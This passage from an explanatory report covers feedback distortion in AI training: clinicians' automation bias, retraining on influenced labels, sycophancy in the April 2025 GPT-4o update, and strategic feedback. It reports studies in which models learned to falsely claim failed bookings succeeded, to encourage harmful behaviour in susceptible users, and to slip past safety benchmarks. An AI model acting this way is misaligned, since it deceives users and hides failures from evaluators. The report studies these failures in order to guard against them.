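A nurse who sees the tool's rating first doesn't give an independent verdict, even when reviewing every rating. The nurse may accept a wrong rating because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much. A nurse who disagrees may still correct the rating too little because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

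The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. If a hospital had stored the very experienced radiologists' answers as labels, more than half of those labels would have been wrong on images where the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were staged and included more errors than a good product would make, so accuracy may be higher in practice.

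Training people to use AI doesn't remove the effect. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice.

People seem to resist bad advice better if they commit to an answer first. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly varied whether trainee teachers answered before seeing an AI's recommendation. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and half contained a plausible error. The table gives the results for 148 participants.

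| | Answered before seeing the advice | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Final answer right, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

The small difference with good advice could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real disadvantage. People can also anchor on their own first answer and then reject a sound correction. The trainees who answered first still abandoned a right answer in 10.3% of the cases with misleading advice, so answering first reduces the tool's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

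### Retraining on records that the tool has influenced

Many hospitals would treat the final decision as the right answer. For now, we assume that nurses never change a right rating among the 1,000. They correct 60 of the tool's 100 errors and leave 40. The final decisions match the tool's ratings in 940 cases, so the tool appears to be 94% accurate when it is 90% accurate. The 40 remaining errors go into the training data as right answers. A new version that learned these labels perfectly would be right 96% of the time but would score 100% against them, and the hospital would have no sign of the remaining errors.

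In the original example, nurses also changed 45 ratings that were right. The final decisions then match the tool in 895 cases, 855 where it was right and 40 where it was wrong. The apparent accuracy of 89.5% is very close to the true figure because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out in the total, but the training data still contains 85 wrong labels.

Whether nurses catch the 40 errors in later rounds depends on why they missed them. If they were distracted, they may catch most of the errors next time. If the cases are deceptive, or the nurses check less because the tool has improved, the errors can persist through every update.

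#### When mistakes become labels

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines the worst version of this loop. In its example, a model wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die, doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the record supports the prediction. The researchers simulated this with about 31,000 records from a Boston hospital, updating a model each year and assuming that every false alarm became a recorded death.

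False alarms matter a great deal when the outcome is rare. If 50 of 1,000 patients would die anyway and the model wrongly flags 19% of the other 950, up to about 180 false deaths could be recorded on top of the 50 real ones. A flagging threshold chosen for the best initial score produced that 19% rate. A more cautious threshold, with a rate of 9%, gave better results over the long run. Large networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could fit the false labels more closely. Frequent updates did little extra harm if the developer kept the old data, but did more if each update dropped the oldest records.

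Adam and colleagues also tried programs that search for suspicious labels. On one dataset, these worked reasonably well on random mistakes but did poorly on mistakes that came from the model. On a second dataset, none did better than chance at finding the model's mistakes. A model's errors follow a pattern, so they look consistent with one another and don't stand out from similar cases as random errors do.

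The model deteriorated less when the simulation removed half of the false labels at random, as an attentive user might, than when a stricter threshold halved its errors. This is encouraging for systems that people supervise, but real users probably miss deceptive cases more often than easy ones, so their corrections would help less than the simulated ones.

#### When success damages the labels

A correct prediction can also make a label misleading. If a tool warns that a patient is deteriorating and doctors intervene in time, the record shows a high-risk patient who did well. A model retrained on such records may learn to rate similar patients as low-risk. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that this effect can make a new risk score inaccurate when it replaces one that already guides treatment.

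*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one test, a model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care, and the simulation assumed that doctors prevented 5% of the deaths it had correctly predicted. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 44% to 27% after one round of retraining. In the version published in 2023, models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Results fluctuated widely between updates, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

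A simulation based on a tool in clinical use gave milder results. CHARTwatch has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked the patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and those who agreed were more likely to act. The researchers used these observations to choose realistic settings for a retraining simulation, with doctors preventing roughly 10% of the correctly predicted events. Each retraining changed the model's AUC by less than 2%, though the losses added up.

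AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who deteriorates than to one who doesn't. It may be the wrong measure here. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, an earlier simulation study, found that AUC can hide the damage from a feedback loop and that the false alarm rate shows it more reliably. The CHARTwatch result is reassuring about how well the model ranks patients, but less informative about how many false alarms staff would get.

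Overall accuracy can also hide a feedback loop. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an image classifier labelled part of its own future training data over 90 rounds. Its accuracy rose by about two percentage points because its training data grew tenfold, but its tendency to label too many images as dogs also grew. A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) began with an unbiased model whose decisions made the outcomes more extreme. Retraining pushed its estimates for two groups in opposite directions, until each was off by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates then stopped drifting, which shows that a model can be stable while still being inaccurate.

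### Outcomes that nobody sees

Later outcomes don't solve these problems, because a hospital sees only the outcome of the option that staff chose. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the standard example, bail. A court can learn whether a released defendant commits another offence, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released.

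Decisions can make this gap permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that influence the population and determine who gets a label, as when a lender learns about repayment only from people it accepts. If the model wrongly rejects a whole group, nobody in that group can prove it wrong by repaying a loan, but if it wrongly accepts people, the lender can learn from their defaults. A triage tool has a milder form of the problem. If a nurse changes "urgent" to "routine" and the patient is fine after waiting, the hospital learns that waiting was safe. But if the nurse accepts "urgent" and the patient recovers, nobody knows whether the patient needed quick treatment.

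People can draw the wrong conclusion even when they see the outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 invented patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or slightly sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless. In the second of two experiments, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating was 0 for both.

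On average, each physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so the physicians saw many recoveries after treatment and few without it. The AI's label therefore affected both their decisions and the evidence they had for judging those decisions. Some trust in the AI was reasonable, because the disease was fictional and the physicians had no other information. Doctors may do better in their own field.

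Treatment also affects what a model can learn from the inputs. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) notes that an unplanned blood test can reveal that a doctor already suspects something. A triage tool might similarly learn to associate a second pulse reading with a "routine" rating, because nurses take one when they doubt an "urgent" rating. It would then repeat the nurses' suspicions instead of assessing the patient, and would fail on patients who had not yet had a second reading.

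### A study that reduced overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%

If corrections are unreliable, a fall in their number is hard to interpret. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a framework based on confidence scores reduced "clinician override rates" from 87.64% to 33.29%, although no clinician accepted or overrode anything in the study.

The researchers took 6,689 cases of heart and circulatory disease from a public database of patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, produced a diagnosis for each case and rated its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then combined the confidence rating, the similarity between the model's diagnosis and the recorded one, and a score for the length of the diagnosis. If the total fell below a threshold, the researchers counted the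 case as an override.

For diagnoses that the model rated as clearly explained, the formula was

0.50 × confidence + 0.30 × similarity + 0.20 × length,

with a threshold of 0.55. Suppose the confidence score is 0.9, the similarity only 0.2 and the length ideal, which scores 1. The total is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.71, so the diagnosis counts as accepted although it barely resembles the one in the patient's record. The reported finding that high confidence leads to few overrides follows largely from the formula, in which confidence has the largest weight in most cases.

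Adjusting the weights and thresholds lowered the override rate from 87.64%. Lowering a threshold can reduce such a rate without improving any diagnosis. Yu and colleagues did not measure decision quality or patient outcomes, so the study provides no evidence that fewer overrides meant better decisions. They plan to compare the formula's overrides with those of physicians. The formula would need changes before live use, because a new patient has no recorded diagnosis to compare with.

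Fewer overrides by real users can also be a bad sign. In the table of 1,000 ratings, nurses fixed 60 errors and introduced 45, so 91.5% of the final decisions were right. If the nurses stopped checking, overrides would fall from 105 to zero and accuracy would fall to 90%. A hospital should report the override rate along with the share of overrides that were right and the share of errors that nurses caught.

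### Remedies and their costs

#### Recording a judgement before the advice

Adam and colleagues recommend recording clinicians' opinions both before the prediction appears and immediately after, for a random fraction of patients. The first opinion is free of the tool's influence, and comparing the two shows how strong that influence is. Recording the extra opinions takes clinicians' time. If a triage tool rates 300 patients a day, sampling 5% of them adds 15 judgements a day, or about 5,500 a year. That is enough to measure the tool's influence but may be too few for training, and some cases will be too urgent to include.

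The tool must not see the user's first judgement before it answers. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which clinicians worked with an AI on diagnoses. In a comparison of the AI's answers in 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered independently, and in 48% when it had seen the clinician's list first. The clinician may take this agreement as confirmation, although the AI is partly repeating what it was told.

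#### Withholding advice

A hospital could hide the tool's rating for a small random group of patients. The labels for these patients would show what nurses decide without the tool, so any mistakes in them would be the nurses' own. But if the tool helps, these patients would lose the benefit. Showing the rating as soon as the nurse has decided would limit the harm.

Another policy is to hide only the advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. The policy reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more conditions that patients had. Some users may take silence to mean that the tool found nothing, so the screen should state that the tool is giving no advice.

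It may be better to show the advice with a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six cases, with serious errors in its advice on three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the advice. But users may then come to depend on the traffic light, and if all the models share a mistake, a green light makes users even less likely to correct it.

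#### Expert review

Experts can check cases without seeing the tool's rating or the nurse's decision. With the numbers in the first table, 100 flagged ratings would contain about 57 errors, while 100 unflagged ratings would contain four or five. Reviewing flagged cases therefore finds more errors per review, but only a random sample of unflagged cases shows what nurses miss. A developer needs both, and should record the sampling rates to weight the results correctly. Review is expensive, and the knee X-rays show that even a panel may not settle the answer.

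#### Later outcomes

Patient outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they take time to appear, and treatment affects them. The hospital therefore needs to record whether the advice changed what staff did. Vaid and colleagues also recommend this, because most ways of repairing the labels require this information.

One fix is to leave out cases that the tool may have influenced. Colacci and colleagues tried removing patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them, and found that this may help. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked better than more complicated methods. However, both rules also discard ordinary false alarms, and a model needs those examples to learn to avoid similar errors.

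Experts can estimate what would have happened when a treatment decision prevents an outcome from being observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients when treatment decisions left it unknown whether they would have recovered. It evaluates the model separately on patients with known outcomes and patients with only expert estimates. This matters because doctors who are too pessimistic about a kind of patient may stop treatment early and then, as experts, estimate that the patient would not have recovered.

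## When users approve of the wrong answer

Users can judge outputs honestly and still prefer one that serves them worse. If developers train on that preference, the model becomes sycophantic. This happened to ChatGPT in 2025, when it had 500 million weekly users.

### Ratings come before consequences

Users normally rate advice before they see its results, so their ratings depend on what they expect to happen, and the advice itself can change that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help simulated customers choose products. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. A customer who believes the chatbot is satisfied at once and discovers the problem only after paying.

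### Agreement is pleasant

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, sided with people who asked for personal advice. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all with a community verdict that they were. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

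The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had judged them at fault, and read a reply that affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an affirming or a critical chatbot.

Affirming replies made people more convinced they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They also made people less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. People still rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. A friendlier tone did not significantly change how people judged the dispute, so the effect came from what the reply endorsed.

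The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. The researchers also heard only one side of the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right to feel confident. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people gave higher ratings to worse advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with four sets of instructions. They measured how often it still gave the right answer after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

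| Instructions | Right answers after pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| None | 59.6% |
| Be supportive, criticise gently | 44.7% |
| Agree with the user | 8.7% |

In a separate test, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of these versions. They gave the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, versus 4.41 for the version without instructions, and rated it lower for respect and trust. The two agreeable versions did no better than the one without instructions, perhaps because it already agreed with users most of the time. The instructions changed the model's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so participants may have objected to how it disagreed.

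### Useful help can be unwelcome

Users can also rate help poorly because it demands effort. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, published by Microsoft Research in October 2026, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues had 297 people each write two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half the participants had extra panels for specifying their reader and aim, and then planning the parts of the task, before the assistant wrote a draft. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

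A language model scored the briefs from 1 to 4. The panels raised the average score by 0.09 points, a small gain of about 0.3 standard deviations. People who had used them still scored 0.07 points higher on the second brief. Human raters read 107 of the briefs and found gains of more than 0.4 points on both the first and the second. But they saw the original formatting, and the extra headings in briefs written with the panels may have impressed them.

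Participants with the panels nevertheless rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. Training on those ratings would encourage a developer to remove a feature that improved the work. The lower ratings were partly reasonable, because the first brief took 28 minutes with the panels and 16 without. A helpfulness rating reflects both the quality of the result and the effort of getting it, so a developer interested in quality has to measure it separately.

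Criticism can lower ratings too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that users of an AI reviewer for research papers found it less helpful as it became more critical. They also considered its comments on weaknesses the least accurate part of the review. Some of those comments may have been wrong, but we can't tell from the ratings how many. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), people who liked more of an AI's prompts for writing about gratitude also had a more pleasant experience, but their measured well-being did not improve significantly more than other participants'.

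### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the ChatGPT case. After an update, GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

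An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

candid: 0.8 − 0.3*w*
flattering: 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering reply scores higher once *w*, the weight on approval, exceeds about 0.43. Two changes that each add 0.25 to *w* would pass if tested separately, but together they raise it to 0.5, which is enough for the flattering reply to score higher.

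OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a live comparison of two versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test of approval is a poor check on a model trained for approval, because the same bias affects both the test and the training.

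The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing.

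### Training on users who can be manipulated

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced worse behaviour in simulations, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process.

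| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking had worked, when a hidden error had stopped it | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A conversation in which they tried the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
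| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the therapy setting, the researchers also tried making only some users susceptible. When just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background details. It encouraged harmful behaviour in them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could have given a developer false confidence. Second, they had another model discard harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and more often steered users away from making one, which was harder to detect.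 Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training, and no change when 2% of users were susceptible.

Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users. Their results therefore show what training can do when some users reward harm, but not how many real users would. The booking case is the most relevant to decision support because anyone who couldn't see the error might have approved, not only a gullible user. A triage tool could gain approval the same way by saying it had checked a patient's history when the search had failed.

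Later data from real conversations makes the assumption about users more plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or in which the user handed over decisions that should reflect those values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up more often than average. This correlation may partly reflect which users choose to leave ratings.

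### Rewarding calm or pleased users

Emotional cues are even more vulnerable to this problem than ratings. A nurse can decide to give unwelcome advice a good rating, but a frown comes sooner and is harder to control.

Rewarding an AI when its users are calm can therefore discourage necessary warnings. In the earlier example of a nurse with no free beds, this meant the AI earned more reward for rating an urgent patient "routine" when the hospital reviewed few cases.

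Training for a pleasant style can also reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the warmer versions. The models' error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points across four sets of factual questions, and by 8.6 points on medical ones. The warm models' error rates were 11.9 points higher than the originals' when users said they were sad, and 11 points higher when users stated a false belief.

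Models trained on the same conversations in a cold style mostly did as well as before or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss. General tests of knowledge and mathematics showed the loss only in the smallest model. The study fine-tuned models on rewritten text, so it is only indirect evidence about rewards based on users' emotional cues, but those rewards would probably favour warmth too.

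Even if a developer uses emotional cues only to choose between two wordings of the same warning, the training can change what the model says as well as how it says it. The developer can reduce this risk by having one model set the triage rating and another write the explanation. Only the second would learn from emotional cues, and software could check that the explanation still matched the rating.

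The rating model also shouldn't receive the nurse's identity or mood. Otherwise, it could learn to warn only the nurses who take warnings calmly, much as the model in the therapy simulation learned to treat susceptible users differently.

### Asking for the rating later

OpenAI said in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But a later rating is better than an immediate one only if the user has learned something in the meantime.

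Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs, and most still held them after acting on them. Asking for ratings later would correct the approval in the first group, but users in the second would probably approve again.

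Continued use is not a safe substitute for a delayed rating. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were 13% more willing to return to the affirming AI, so rewarding return visits could also encourage an AI to affirm users too readily.

### Rating after the outcome

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), the evaluator sees a likely outcome before giving feedback. After the customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates what happens next, and the evaluator compares the chatbots' service. The simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

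The television example shows the difference. Liang and colleagues count a purchase that fails the customer's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable product as 1. Suppose the false claim makes the customer 90% sure that a television has 8K resolution. The expected benefit is then

- by the customer's belief: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
- by the simulation, which uses the real specifications: −1

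An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0 either way. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie, and hindsight rewards the truth.

The researchers trained the chatbots on feedback from a language model, then tested them with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
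| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings in the first row are almost the same for both chatbots, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

Shopping is an easy case because a list of specifications shows whether the product is suitable. A simulation of a patient would be much less certain, and if it were consistently wrong about some illness, a tool trained on it would learn the same error. The study also gave no new information to people who had bought nothing, so someone whom the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower their second rating. Hospitals have the same problem when nobody can learn what would have happened under the other triage rating.

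Using real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors but takes longer. At the end of a shift, a hospital could show nurses what happened to a sample of their patients and ask them to rate the tool's advice. It should also show them the information the tool had when it gave the advice, because reasonable advice can precede a bad outcome that nobody could have foreseen.

### Rewarding accuracy separately

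A separate accuracy reward can counteract the reward for users' approval, but only while it has enough weight. In the GPT-4o case, the main reward did this until other changes weakened its influence. Developers should therefore test the full mix of rewards after every change, as well as each new reward on its own.

The accuracy reward should come from cases with known answers rather than from a second model trained on human preferences, which may share users' weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user.

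A triage tool's training cases should include both good and bad objections. If a nurse writes "looks fine to me" about a patient who later proved to be seriously ill, training should reward the tool for keeping its "urgent" rating. If the nurse reports a normal second pulse reading and the patient was well, training should reward the tool for changing the rating. Training only on bad objections would teach the tool to reject good ones too. The results from Naveed and Fain suggest that user satisfaction may fall as accuracy under pressure improves, so a hospital should decide beforehand how large a fall it will accept.

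### Tests that can block a release

General benchmarks did not detect most of the damage from warmth training or the harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues' simulations. A release test therefore needs to recreate the situations in which people will use the tool. For triage, developers could run the same patient through the tool several times, changing only the nurse's comment, for example from no comment to "I'm sure this is routine" or "I can't cope with another urgent one". None of these comments contains medical information, so any change in the rating counts as a failure.

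Developers should report results separately for each kind of user. If a model misleads 80% of a susceptible group that makes up 2% of users, and no one else, its overall failure rate is 1.6%, which would pass a test with a 2% limit. Test cases written to represent inexperienced, deferential or distressed users would make the problem obvious.

Some effects appear only when people use the system. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people changed their beliefs or decisions. Such studies take too long to repeat each time a model changes if it changes every few hours, but a developer could run one before adding a new source of reward.

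Developers should also set the limits before they see the A/B results. OpenAI knew about its testers' concerns but released the update because users liked it.

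## Strategic and malicious feedback

Most of the misleading feedback described so far is sincere, but people also give feedback they know to be false, for different reasons. A nurse may mark every long explanation as useless to get shorter ones. A doctor may override good advice because a manager is watching, or withhold a correction for fear that the tool will replace them. An attacker may praise a false answer so that the model's next version repeats it to everyone. These cases need different defences, and a defence against attackers can make the doctor's problem worse.

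### Exaggerating to get one's way

Suppose three nurses say how many reasons the triage tool should show with each rating, and they want 2, 3 and 4. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 3. If the nurse who wants 4 reports 10, the mean becomes 5 and the median stays 3.

If the tool uses the mean, this nurse's best lie is 7, because (2 + 3 + 7)/3 = 4, which is what the nurse wants. The others can exaggerate too. On a scale from 0 to 10, the nurses stop exaggerating only when their reports reach 0, 0 and 10. The mean is then 3.3, close to where it started, but the nurse who wanted 3 has had to report 0, and the reports are useless as a record of what anyone wants.

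With the median, the nurse who wants 4 gains nothing by lying. They could move it only by reporting less than 3, which would push it further from 4. This protection holds when each person has one favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. The median doesn't prevent collusion, since any two of the three nurses can set it together.

People can exaggerate in preference pairs too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that standard preference learning can act like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative ranked below it. Suppose five nurses rank three wordings of a warning. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C, so A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A falls to 6 points and B wins, although three of the five nurses prefer A.

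### Workers who are being judged

The best field evidence that being judged distorts people's decisions to override an AI comes from freelance work. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 people through the job site Upwork to categorise 50 blurred images each. They chose a category, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time and that an evaluator's score would affect who got a second job at twice the pay. The evaluator saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also how often they had switched.

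When the evaluator could see whether workers switched to the AI's recommendation, they did so on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Over 50 images, that is about two more rejected recommendations and 1.4 more wrong answers. The workers knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be on the same AI-assisted task. Telling them the evaluator had heard about their good track record did not help.

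Almog explains the loss with a threshold. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. If they expect a penalty for relying on AI that matters as much to them as 10 percentage points of accuracy, they switch only when they are less than 75% sure. They then keep an answer they are 80% sure of, although the AI is more likely to be right. Training the AI on that override would penalise a good recommendation.

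The workers' fear had some basis. When Almog rehired some of them to rate one another, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended only on accuracy.

Almog fixed the number of second jobs partly to keep the fear of replacement from affecting the results. Evidence on that fear is more limited. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) found in a survey experiment that US full-time workers withheld expertise when they learned that workplace data could train AI to replicate it. A feedback log does not distinguish users who withhold corrections from users who are satisfied.

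Workers can also fake approval. *Make Way for the Algorithms*, a field study by Stella Pachidi and colleagues, followed a telecoms company that introduced algorithms to find sales opportunities. The account managers disliked the new approach but pretended to use it, and the data scientists hid how little the account managers used it. Management concluded that the algorithms worked and adopted them fully. The account managers eventually lost their jobs, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020). The study concerns how management judged the algorithms, not how the algorithms learned, but similar pretence could distort the training of a tool that learns from whether users accept its suggestions.

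Two other figures are weaker evidence. In *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019), each employee's ratings of themselves and their colleagues would have ranked that employee, on average, 6.5 percentile points higher than the actual result. Some of that gap may be honest overconfidence. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the AI company Writer and the firm Workplace Intelligence in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. But "sabotage" included using unapproved AI tools, so the figure is a poor measure of false feedback.

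A hospital can remove much of the incentive by keeping individual override records away from the managers who evaluate staff, but fear of replacement is harder to remove. Participants in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) expected to share more expertise with AI if they received credit and could review, correct or withdraw what they had contributed. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* describes a trial that tests the effect of credit directly. Employees of a large consulting firm can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and a randomly chosen half receive recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so. The trial runs until July 2027.

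### How much damage one person can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models exaggeration mathematically. In the model, *k* labelers each compare *n* pairs of outputs. Every output has numerical features, such as length or formality, and every labeler has a weight for each feature. An output's value to a labeler is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the labeler's weight for it. An honest labeler chooses between two outputs with the probabilities that reward models normally assume for preference pairs. A strategic labeler invents different weights and answers every comparison as someone with those weights would.

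The developer wants the policy with the highest welfare, meaning the average value to all labelers. A strategic labeler cares only about their own true value. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by reporting false weights, whatever the others report.

In one of the paper's examples, output A has 0.5 of each of two features, while output B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature and labeler 2 only about the second.

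| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to labeler 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value that labeler 1 reports after inventing a dislike of the second feature | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total that the method then sees | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the choice from A to B. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.5.

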